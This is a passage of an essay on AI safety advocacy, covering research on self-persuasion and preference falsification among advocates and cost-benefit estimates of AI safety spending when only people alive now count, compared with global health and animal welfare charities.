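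Some of the people who argued for the policy were reminded that they were free to refuse, while others were simply told to write. This made no difference to how much their opinions changed, which is a problem for the theory of cognitive dissonance that the experiment was testing. It also suggests that employees who write a leaflet on their boss's orders may change their own opinions by doing so.

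### The debaters

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from competitive debating, where organisers decide at random who argues for which side. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments between 2019 and 2021, two in person and two online. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and filled in one survey just before they spoke and another after the hour-long debate. Because the assignment was random, it must have caused any average difference between the two sides beyond statistical noise.

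The survey had three main measures:

1. Debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
2. They estimated the chance that their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which separated confidence in the case from confidence in their own speaking.
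3. They divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Before anybody had spoken, the two sides already differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 in their confidence in the strength of the case. The difference in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. After an hour of listening to each other, the debaters reported more arguments for the other side than before, so they had been paying attention. But their views were not much closer together. The gap on the facts was about 5 points, and the gap in confidence was about 8.

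Schwardmann and colleagues paid debaters for accurate answers, and raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no significant effect. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased about the strength of their case. The problem persists even though the debating community knows about it; the adjudicators correctly predicted that debaters would talk themselves into their positions.

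These effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation and roughly a fifth of the average effect in comparable laboratory studies. The debaters also argued a side for only an afternoon and might argue the opposite side of a similar issue the next day, whereas professional advocates may argue the same case for ten years. The tournament results can't show whether advocates' bias would build up over that time or nearly all of it would appear in the first fifteen minutes.

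Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the bias came from preparation. Debaters collected more arguments for their own side and then didn't correct for that imbalance. The cynical publicist could make the same mistake as easily as anyone else, which makes the experiments with paid speakers less reassuring. Debaters whose beliefs fit their assigned side also got higher marks. A movement that promotes its most persuasive speakers may therefore end up with leaders who are more convinced than its average member, even if nobody's beliefs change.

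Arguing the longtermist case for AI safety gives advocates a motive to believe that the future will be enormous and good, while arguing the near-term case gives them a motive to overestimate how likely catastrophe is and how soon it will happen. The near-term motive is more worrying because those are the estimates the field most needs to get right when it chooses between a two-year project and a fifteen-year one. Even sincere advocates are at risk, since collecting arguments for one side can also strengthen a belief they already had.

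### Doubts that nobody hears

A speaker can also keep her beliefs but hide them from her colleagues. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the economist Timur Kuran, who distinguishes the private preference a person would express without social pressure from the public preference she actually expresses. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

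In an office of ten people, six might privately think that the date in the group's leaflet is too early. Each doubter has heard the other nine repeat the date, so she concludes that very few others doubt it and keeps her doubt to herself. The next recruit then hears all ten repeat it. This happens only when what people say differs from what they think, so it mainly affects those who offer reasons they don't hold, or who leave out the reasons and doubts that matter most to them.

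No one seems to have measured how common this is in AI safety, but a story from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looks like an example. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might kill everyone, starting in as little as three years. If Soares read his fellow guests correctly, they had been hiding their fears from someone who shared them.

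Members of the movement could have hidden doubts about the older argument too. AE Studio's surveys found effective altruists lukewarm about longtermism in 2024, and some of them may have felt that way when the movement was still promoting it.

Even people who say exactly what they believe can become too sure of it when others agree with them. In *If you agree with me, it must be true*, Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff (2026) asked participants to choose between pairs of job applicants with deliberately ambiguous profiles. A fictitious partner then made the same choices or different ones. Across four experiments with 1,342 people, those whose partner agreed later credited the applicants they had chosen with more good qualities and the ones they had rejected with fewer. The partner was a stranger and had given no reasons. An advocate who moves from a sceptical audience to a sympathetic one may likewise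 become surer of her forecast without learning anything new about AI.

### Arguing about the truth and arguing about the message

Movements argue about their beliefs, often fiercely. In a 1993 study of the nuclear disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, Benford found frame disputes, which are about what is true, throughout the movement. These disputes affected how the movement organised itself, how its groups got on and how members saw themselves. According to Benford and Snow, he concluded that the disputes did both harm and good.

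Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 had a frame resonance dispute, a disagreement about how to present the danger. The California bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. His friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived in a milder form. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were talking about regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a favour to established companies, so he thought politicians had never understood that extinction was the issue. He also thought that people who believed everyone might die would look suspicious if they asked only for annual reports.

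Soares admits that the veto doesn't show which of these views is right. His better evidence is the response to his book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise and one gave qualified praise. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they emailed replied. The friend was impressed by the endorsements, but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. The endorsements also reflect the views of only a few prominent readers, so they are weak evidence of how legislators would vote.

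A movement gets into trouble when it answers a factual question with a point about tactics. Suppose a researcher says that 2030 is too early a date for catastrophe, and a colleague replies that saying so will weaken their case in Washington. The colleague may well be right, but the researcher still doesn't know whether the date is wrong. The temptation to reply this way is greater with the newer argument about near-term catastrophe because more of its appeal depends on the date.

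Soares is impatient with disputes over whether AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone or "only" about 25%, because they make people sound hesitant when a politician asks what they think. He has a point, since either figure would justify drastic action by the politician. Inside the field, though, the difference can matter a lot. Someone choosing between joining an AI company to make it safer and campaigning to close it might reasonably decide differently at 25% than at 90%.

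### Fear and the sense that one can succeed

Speakers can discourage themselves by stressing a threat, even when they are honest about it. In *You Could Be the 100th Monkey*, based on four years of fieldwork, Benford (1993) found that disarmament activists lost confidence as they emphasized how severe and urgent the threat was, and relied on a sense of duty instead.

The finding comes from observing one movement, and other things could have discouraged its members, including the arms race itself. But repeating "this is enormous and we have almost no time" plausibly makes a small group feel helpless. The appeal to duty has its own drawback. People who work out of duty have less reason to ask whether the work is succeeding, so they may keep going with a failing project when they should try another.

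Losing hope also weakens the near-term case more than the long-term one, because the near-term case can't use the number of future lives to justify work that is unlikely to succeed. If someone who counts only people alive now comes to believe that almost nothing can be done in time, her own argument gives her a reason to leave the movement.

### Barnes's worry about getting stuck

Barnes was less concerned about what advocates would come to believe than about what the movement would be unable to notice. His argument resembles the one Donders made against Zabel's memo, and goes roughly like this:

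1. Perhaps preventing global catastrophes is the best use of an impartial person's money only if longtermism is true.
2. Longtermism may be false.
3. If both are so, impartial people should switch to helping the people and animals alive now.
4. People who joined because of the catastrophes themselves, without first learning to compare causes impartially, won't switch.

The movement would then keep spending money in the wrong place, and its members would have no reason to reconsider. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Barnes, was unsure about the change overall. He also worried that a focus on catastrophes might crowd out a broader view of history, including the idea that this could be the most important century.

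Several people in the thread rejected the first step. Ian David Moss said that in rough calculations at the Effective Institutions Project, few options did better than catastrophe prevention, even over a ten-year horizon, if one accepts very uncertain expected values. His team hadn't yet included animal welfare, the alternative Barnes had in mind. Greenblatt thought that preventing catastrophes would easily come out ahead if survivors could expect advanced technology to make their lives vastly better. Whether AI safety remains a strong priority when only present people count depends on the arithmetic, and if it does, the people in Barnes's story are already in the right field.

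People like Vanessa, who were never longtermists, would have nothing to reconsider if a philosopher refuted longtermism. For them, the fourth step describes consistency rather than a failure to update.

Barnes's argument is strongest against longtermists who recruit people with reasons they themselves consider insufficient. Even then, Barnes overlooks that the newer argument makes a mistake easier to correct. A recruit who joined because catastrophe seemed likely by 2035 has a clear reason to reconsider if the forecast moves back by decades. New evidence about AI forecasts also arrives every month, while nobody expects an experiment to show that longtermism is false. And step 4 may be true of nearly everyone. A person who has spent ten years on AI safety has a salary, colleagues and specialised skills, and she might find it hard to leave even if she had compared causes carefully before joining.

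### Who was being candid?

Barnes also objected on grounds of integrity. He thought that, as a general rule, it was probably bad to persuade people to do something for one reason without telling them that you want them to do it for another. He also found the speed of the change disorienting. The movement had gone from loudly promoting longtermism around the launch of MacAskill's book to practically disowning the word, and hardly anyone had admitted or explained the change.

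The rule doesn't apply to people who say what they believe, and it applies only partly to people who stress one of their reasons. If AI may kill the listener, that matters to her whatever the speaker's motive. Suppose a man warns his neighbour that their historic building is on fire. He may care mostly about the building, but she still has good reason to leave. He would be deceiving her only if he hid his priorities and then sent her back inside for the paintings. Similarly, a longtermist who recruits someone by warning of a danger to her family, and then gives her work that matters only to people in the distant future, owes her an explanation at the start.

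Townsend answered that Giving What We Can had published both kinds of reason for its new label. That seems to meet Barnes's condition about transparency, at least for donors who read those reasons. Barnes's complaint that the wider change received little public explanation is harder to answer. Zabel explained the change in a memo, but she had circulated a draft for about a year before publishing it.

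Arepo thought Barnes had the history backwards, and that the talk before the change had been "substantially more dishonest". He meant posts like Nanda's and Alexander's, whose warnings he found very misleading because they came from people who took seriously only disasters that leave almost no survivors. He was also uncomfortable with how much the movement had supported MacAskill's book.

This criticism seems unfair to Nanda, because Nanda was sympathetic to moral views on which the deaths themselves are most of what matters. But Arepo is right that the older style of argument is no more candid than the newer one.

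Soares has almost the opposite complaint. He thinks many people who understand the danger, especially in Washington, understate it to seem respectable. His test is whether a speaker has plainly said what the key issue is and how dire she thinks it is. Someone who believes superintelligence is the pressing danger fails this test if she says only that nobody wants terrorists to use AI to make bioweapons. She believes what she says, but it is a minor reason for her concern and she has left out the main one. He thinks this is useless at best, and often harmful because listeners can tell that something is off.

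Soares demands candour, which doesn't require everybody to share his pessimism. One commenter supported this advice despite disagreeing with him about a lot, including the claim in his book's title. People who think there is a real risk and that society is doing too little about it can say so plainly. Another commenter agreed about speaking plainly but thought it was a mistake to treat a contentious claim as obvious, since listeners then feel unable to ask why anyone believes it.

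A norm of courage could still turn into pressure to give higher numbers. A researcher who puts the risk at 3% might start to feel like a coward when everyone else says 50%. Soares wrote that hardly anyone who has studied the issues thinks the chance of disaster is "really small". Commenters objected that they knew of informed sceptics who put it at around 1%, and he replied that he had allowed for exceptions. Readers of that thread at least saw the disagreement, which they would have missed if the sceptics had kept quiet for the sake of the cause.

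### If the date passes

Benford and Snow's review lists three factors that make a frame credible, though it has no study of what happens to a movement when its deadline passes. The first is whether people can point to events that seem to fit the frame. The second is consistency, both among a movement's claims and between its claims and its actions. Soares's complaint about SB 1047 is about consistency, because he thought the drafters' demands were too modest for the danger. The third factor is the standing of the people who speak for the movement.

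A quiet 2030 would weaken the first of these, but how much it should weaken it depends on what people had predicted. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views. On one of them there is a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and on the other there is a 5% chance. If 2030 passes without it, the weight she gives to the first view should fall to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.34.

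Moving from 50% to about 34% is a real change of mind, but far from a refutation. An audience that had heard "we have until 2030" would probably be much less forgiving, as climate campaigners may find with their own date.

If a warning of extinction comes true, nobody is left to give the forecasters credit, so the public only ever sees the warnings that don't come true. Even if a campaign prevented a catastrophe in 2030, the forecast would look from outside much like a mistake.

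If a predicted date proved wrong, the people hurt most would be those who had offered it without believing it, because they would have no honest explanation. Those who had stated a probability could point to what they wrote at the time. An organisation that changed its date without saying so would also be inconsistent. 80,000 Hours did better by noting its later forecast for AGI in a footnote, although a footnote is easy to miss.

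### What might help

Advocates can answer most of Barnes's integrity objection by publishing all their reasons and indicating how much each one matters. They don't need philosophical jargon to do this. In Barnes's thread, Stephen Clare suggested that people could talk about "caring for future generations", a phrase he found warm and one that would be familiar to environmentalists and in many indigenous traditions. A longtermist can add one sentence about this after the one about the danger to people alive today.

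Full disclosure probably does little to reduce self-persuasion, and some other obvious remedies also look weak. The debaters stayed biased even though they heard an hour of opposing arguments and had a financial incentive to be accurate.

Whether people read the evidence before or after learning which side they are on may matter more. In a 1995 experiment described in Schwardmann and colleagues' survey of earlier work, 94 people negotiated in pairs to settle a fictitious lawsuit. Some learned their side before reading the case materials and others afterwards. Opponents who learned their side afterwards were about $26,000 closer together on what would be fair. A later replication found effects about half as large, which is still substantial. An AI safety organisation could copy this by having its staff write down their forecasts before anyone discusses the campaign.

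It could also ask people who don't make the argument for a living. At the online tournaments, the adjudicators answered the same factual questions as the debaters, and their average fell between the two sides' averages. A group's accountant or a friendly academic in another field might play a similar role, if they know enough to judge. Anonymous staff surveys would help with the doubts Kuran describes, because the six doubters in the office of ten would find out about each other.

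Organisations can also say in advance what would change their minds. A useful statement would give a probability and a date, name some developments the organisation expects by then, and say which projects it would drop if they didn't happen. It could also answer Barnes's question of whether the organisation would still do this work if future generations didn't count. Opponents will quote such a statement if the forecast turns out to be wrong, so a campaign group might hesitate to publish one. A funder or research institute that decides where other people will spend their careers has less excuse for not publishing one.

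## Is AI safety still a top priority if only people alive now count?

The answer depends on who is paying. The US government values its citizens' lives at millions of dollars each, and on that basis work on AI safety is almost certainly worth the money. An altruist has a much harder choice, because she could instead save a child's life for a few thousand dollars. Her choice depends on how much an extra dollar spent on AI safety would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

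### What should a government pay?

Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Their calculation goes like this:

1. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%.
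2. A constant risk that adds up to 17% over a century is about 1.85% per decade.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people. Each American therefore has at least a 5/9 × 1.85% chance of dying in one this decade, or about 1%. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
4. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
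5. This lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, it saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
6. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
7. If all the benefits arrive after ten years and the government discounts them at 7% a year, they are worth $646 billion today.

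The benefits exceed the cost by about 60%. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Counting only those people leaves about $517 billion in benefits, still more than the package costs.

Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points a better estimate. With that estimate, a 3% discount rate and the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

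The 17% isn't used in the final multiplication, but it makes step 4 believable. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk, which sounds achievable. If the real risk were 0.2%, the same package would have to halve it. The result therefore depends mostly on the 0.1-point cut and the value of a life. The package breaks even with a cut of about 0.06 points on the cautious figures, and about 0.025 points on the department's main figure with the 3% discount rate.

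Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds that match what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This shows how small an effect their argument needs, but it restates the estimate rather than supporting it.

AI is also a surprisingly small part of the package. The listed costs add up to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The package could pass the test because of its pandemic defences even if the AI work achieved nothing, so the AI work needs a separate test. On the same cautious figures, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. If the risk from AI is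 anywhere near 1% a decade, it seems very likely that $10 billion of competent work could lower it by that much.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) reaches a far larger figure, also without counting future generations. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

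His main example assumes a 1% chance of extinction from AI at the end of ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would cut the total risk by a quarter. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years on reducing the risk.

The assumptions about what money can achieve are guesses, and Jones varies them in 10 million simulations. Average spending is 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the right amount is zero. Roughly, spending is worthwhile only if

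(share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate) × (years available) × (value of the lives at stake, in years of GDP) > 1.

In the main example, this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and a selfish society should spend nothing. The case for government spending is strong across a wide range of assumptions, but a government that is confident the risk is tiny, or that money can't reduce it, has no reason to spend. Jones also assumes that companies will develop AI, and leaves aside whether its benefits to people alive now would justify delaying it or speeding it up.

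### Does the longtermist argument ask for too much?

Shulman and Thornley think the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would justify sacrifices that voters won't accept. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. To fund this, it might raise consumption taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks.

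They also think longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures against existential risk already pass that test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation. The total risk is 1%. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

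Ord rejected the charge of overshooting when Shulman and Thornley presented their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that many people believe people abroad matter as much as their neighbours, without concluding that governments must demand vast sacrifices for them. A longtermist can likewise believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on what a state may force its citizens to give up. Other moral views also treat extinction as especially bad, such as the view that we have a duty not to break a chain of generations going back thousands of years. Ord saw no reason why all of these views should overshoot.

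He added that longtermists can consider political feasibility like anybody else, and that his own advice was moderate. In *The Precipice* he suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income protecting its future.

The reply to Ord conceded that some longtermist arguments wouldn't lead governments to overspend, but these arguments don't specify how much spending is enough. An official needs to know how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. Cost-benefit analysis provides that number, while a general sense that extinction is especially bad does not.

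Ord seems right about longtermists, and Shulman and Thornley seem right about the argument. But cost-benefit analysis can also make large demands. On Jones's main assumptions, even entirely selfish people should give up 15.8% of GDP a year, far more than Ord asked for. In theory this isn't a sacrifice, because it reflects what people would pay for their own safety, but voters would probably see it as one.

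### How much does it cost to save one life?

An altruist isn't limited to American lives, and she can compare AI safety with anything else that saves lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell publishes the usual benchmark. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives these average costs per life saved for grants it directed between 2022 and 2024:

- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements
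- $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine
- $4,500 for payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate their babies
- $5,500 for bednets

Shulman and Thornley don't work out a cost per life worldwide, but their figures are enough to do it. The sums that follow are not theirs. If the package prevents a 0.1-point chance of 5 billion deaths, the cost per life is

$400 billion ÷ (0.001 × 5 billion) = $80,000.

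At their preferred 0.5 points, the cost per life saved is $16,000. The first figure is about 15 to 23 times what GiveWell's charities spend to save a life, and the second is about three to five times. To match those charities, the package would have to cut the decade's risk by 1.5 to 2.3 points, but the whole risk was only 1.85%. So although the package looks like good value to the US Treasury, it is a poor use of money for an altruist who counts only people alive now.

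The AI work on its own does much better because it is so cheap. To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, spending $10 billion would have to save 2 million people in expectation, which means cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.04 percentage points. With GiveWell's current figures, the required cut is 0.036 points to match bednets and 0.057 to match vitamin A. If Ord's 10% risk from AI is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 1.05% this decade, so the money would have to remove between 3.5% and 5.5% of this decade's AI risk.

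That is possible, but it's a much stronger claim than the government's test required, because the altruist's threshold of 0.04 points is about 26 times the government's. After discounting, the government was willing to pay roughly $3.6 million to save an American, about 700 times what the altruist pays to save a life. She partly offsets this difference by counting all 5 billion deaths, about 27 times the number of American deaths.

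Malaria mostly kills children under five, who might otherwise live another sixty years, while the average person alive today has about half that left. Counting years instead of lives therefore roughly doubles the reduction in risk that AI work has to achieve. Assuming that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, however, lowers the required reduction by more than a third.

### Earlier estimates

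Gregory Lewis made one of the first careful attempts at this comparison in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would lower it to 0.99%. On these assumptions, saving a year of life for someone already alive would cost $9,200 on average, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Thorstad puts the equivalent for the best global health charities at about $100. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk was a good use of money compared with health care in rich countries, but unlikely to be the best use. He thought people should be suspicious if it came out best on every moral view.

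The forecaster Eli Lifland got a much more favourable result for AI in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), estimating that saving a present life costs $375 through AI safety and $4,500 through global health. His estimate differs from Lewis's mainly because of its empirical assumptions, not its moral ones. Lifland used Ord's 10% risk, ten times Lewis's figure, and assumed that $100 million a year for thirty years would remove a hundredth of that risk, whereas Lewis assumed $1 billion a year.

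Lifland thought the inputs behind the $375 estimate were so weak that he treated estimates within a factor of ten to a hundred as roughly equal, so he didn't conclude that AI safety was clearly ahead of the alternatives. The assumption about what $100 million a year would buy came from an old 80,000 Hours article. In the Twitter discussion, Luke Muehlhauser said he thought AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than that. Lifland concluded that someone who wants to put AI safety well ahead of the alternatives may need to care about future people after all.

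Alexander, whose post Lifland was answering, thought comparing costs per life was somewhat beside the point, because an ordinary person choosing between saving everyone she loves and giving chickens bigger cages won't consult a table of such costs. That is a fair description of how people get interested in a cause, but Lifland was worried about honesty. An advocate who tells a potential recruit that AI safety is the best way to help people alive today is making a claim about cost-effectiveness that may be false.

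*Causes and uncertainty*, a series of Rethink Priorities studies on how to choose between causes, includes a model that counts only people living over the next 120 to 180 years. The researchers invented twelve $100 million projects that differed in how likely they were to work, how much risk they removed and how likely they were to backfire, and estimated how many years of healthy life each would save per $1,000.

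| Spending | Years of healthy life per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Existential risk, most conservative project | 13 |
| Bednets | 19 |
| Existential risk, most optimistic project still judged possible | 844 |

A project had to lower existential risk by about 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as bednets. Some but not all of the projects the researchers thought plausible met this threshold. The projects were hypothetical, so the model can't show which of them real AI safety work resembles.

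Counting the next few generations also includes many more years of life than counting only people alive now. At today's population, 150 years contain about 1.2 trillion years of life, while Lewis estimated that everyone now alive has about 250 billion left in total. If only people alive now count, the figures for existential risk might fall to about a fifth of those in the table, or roughly 3 to 170, while bednets would stay at about 19.

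A donor's attitude to risk also matters. Some of the invented projects had a 45% chance of making things worse if they had any effect. For a donor who cares even slightly more about avoiding harm than about doing good, those projects were worse than doing nothing. Harm is a realistic possibility in AI safety. Lifland thought it unclear whether the field's past efforts, apart from recruiting and training people, had done more good than harm.

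### The comparison with farmed animals

For people who care about animals, the main competitor to AI safety may be animal welfare rather than global health. In the same Rethink Priorities model, campaigns to get hens out of cages produce the equivalent of 1,132 years of healthy human life per $1,000, more than any of the existential risk projects Rethink Priorities judged possible. That figure uses the organization's own estimates of how much hens can suffer or enjoy. With far lower estimates, it drops to 73, which is still better than bednets.

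Lifland estimated that saving the equivalent of one human life costs $450 through animal welfare work, close to his $375 for AI. The animal welfare estimate was based on a low value for chickens, and some commenters thought the true cost was tens or thousands of times lower.

These numbers are irrelevant if "only people alive now" is taken literally, because hens aren't people and most of the hens that a campaign helps haven't hatched yet. As one commenter on Lifland's post pointed out, farmed chickens live between forty days and two years, and farmers usually change the cages for the next flock rather than the current one. Someone who rejects longtermism because future beings don't count should therefore see almost no value in cage-free campaigns. But someone whose objection is that the far future is too uncertain can still care about next year's hens, and may well prioritize them over AI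 safety.

Counting animals could make human extinction look good on balance. It would end factory farming, so someone who thinks farmed animals' lives are bad and gives their suffering heavy weight might see a benefit in extinction, however terrible the human loss. Alexander thought the value of future people was only one of a dozen awkward questions like this.

### How much do future people add?

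Thorstad's objections suggest that leaving out future generations may remove far less of the value of AI safety than longtermist estimates imply. Those estimates run to trillions of lives, so almost all of the value would come from future generations. Besides the point about repeated risk, Thorstad argues that longtermists often forget that a world saved from one danger still faces the others.

Thorstad's example is an influential estimate of the value of biosecurity. It assumed that $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%, and that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. On the most favourable of its three models, a year of life cost between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% per century, which raised the cost to between $50 and $200. He then assumed that spending today could reduce only this century's risk,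 which raised it to between $250 and $1,000. The other two models gave at least $35,000. Both minimums, $250 and $35,000, are above his $100 benchmark for global health, even though the estimates count everyone who will ever live.

The outcome depends heavily on the 20% figure. If total existential risk is 1% per century, the favourable model gives $13 to $50, and biosecurity again beats global health.

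In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Thorstad sets out a simpler model in which risk is the same in every century and each century that humanity reaches has the same value. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction is then worth that fraction of one century of human life, whatever the level of risk. But the benefit to people alive now rises in proportion to the risk. If a century contains about a trillion years of life, people alive now have 250 billion years left and the risk is 20%, counting future people multiplies the value of the work by about 20. If the risk is 50%, it multiplies the value by only 8.

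A factor of 20 could still decide between AI safety and bednets, but it is nothing like the trillions in the longtermist estimates.

Longtermists can reply that the future might be much safer or larger than this model allows, and that even a small chance of such a future dominates the calculation. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) finds that allowing for this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. But on some plausible views of the world, the case then depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. Many people refuse to base decisions on such probabilities, and the case from near-term catastrophe doesn't require them to.

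### Higher risks, nearer dates and more money

Ord's 10% covered a hundred years, and Shulman and Thornley spread it evenly across them. They admitted that the risk might be lower this decade than in later ones, since the critical period for AI could be more than ten years away. That looks less likely now, and 80,000 Hours, for example, is planning for AGI within the next decade. If most of Ord's 10% falls within the next ten years, the risk per year in that period is about ten times as high, even though the total risk is the same.

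Some people have also become more pessimistic, or already were. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the average estimate of existential risk from AI was above 10%. When he allowed for a risk of up to 10% over the next decade or so, rather than up to 2%, average spending in his simulations rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP. The share of simulations in which the best policy was to spend nothing fell from 33% to 13%.

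The altruist's calculation is just as sensitive. For a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people, the table shows how much of the risk $10 billion in spending would have to remove to match GiveWell's charities.

| Chance of AI catastrophe this decade | Share of it that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36–57% |
| 1% | 3.6–5.7% |
| 5% | 0.7–1.1% |
| 10% | 0.4–0.6% |

Lewis's estimate changes in the same way. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, a hundred times what he assumed. If $1 billion still removed a hundredth of each year's risk, a year of life would cost about $92, close to Thorstad's benchmark of $100. For somebody with these newer forecasts, the model makes AI safety look roughly equal to global health, rather than about ninety times worse as it did in 2018.

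But the field also has much more money now. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, four large funders gave about $490 million between them in 2025 and expected to give about $1.7 billion in 2026. The list may count some grants twice, but the increase is too large for that to matter much.

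Funders presumably paid for the most promising projects first. One commenter on Lifland's post, who had written about this for an 80,000 Hours newsletter, guessed that once the world had spent tens of billions of dollars on existential risk, another dollar would do 10 to 100 times less good than a dollar from the first billion. A common assumption is that each doubling of spending reduces risk by the same amount. In that case, an extra dollar does a seventeenth as much good when annual spending is $1.7 billion as it did when spending was $100 million. If the risk also rose tenfold, the extra dollar would do about 60% as much good as before.

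Lifland was less sure that returns diminish so neatly, because AI safety was a young field with no obvious easy wins to use up. Researchers can also now study the kinds of systems they worry about, which could make their work more productive than in 2018. But if forecasts are right that little time is left, some excellent projects will finish too late to help.

Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports Berger's view that new fortunes from AI could produce around $40 billion a year in donations. TNW traces the figure to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who assumed that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would give away a tenth of roughly $370 billion each year. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of these donations, estimates that $6.84 billion a year would go strictly to AI safety,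 about four times what the four large funders expected to give in 2026.

Malaria charities have diminishing returns too, and some of the same donors support them. The funding platform Manifund reports that in August 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest ever grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets.

A donor also has to decide how much to trust each estimate. GiveWell says its recommendations draw on more than 70,000 hours of research a year. One estimate in Lifland's table, for the cost of reducing existential risk in general, came from a grantmaker who said much of it was based on an afternoon's thinking. A donor who discounts such figures by a factor of ten will usually prefer malaria programs. If she takes them at face value and thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing most people this decade, she could reasonably choose AI safety without considering future generations.

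Someone choosing a career may get a different answer from someone choosing a charity. Lifland noted that some people might be unusually well suited to AI safety research, while others might struggle to contribute directly and do more good by donating to global health. A talented machine learning researcher could do far more for AI safety by working on it for a year than by donating her salary, while a surgeon with no interest in computers would probably do more good by paying for bednets.

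## Which work gains support?

A donor who counts only people alive now may still decide to fund AI safety, but she won't rank its projects the way a longtermist would. The case from near-term catastrophe should most help work that

- lowers the chance of mass death within years,
- can show results in that time, and
- makes sense to people who reject longtermism.

This prediction is about shares of funding rather than amounts. AI safety spending has grown so quickly since 2023 that most of the field probably has more money than before, including areas that the newer argument doesn't support.

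Medium-sized disasters matter more on the present-people view. Suppose one project prevents a 10% chance of an attack that would kill a million people, and another prevents a 0.002% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion. Each saves 100,000 lives in expectation, so our donor has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would normally choose to prevent the larger catastrophe, because civilisation might not recover from it.

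### How each kind of work could save lives

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm or cause it on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, uses "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so later that month, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field built on a dataset of 323 events.

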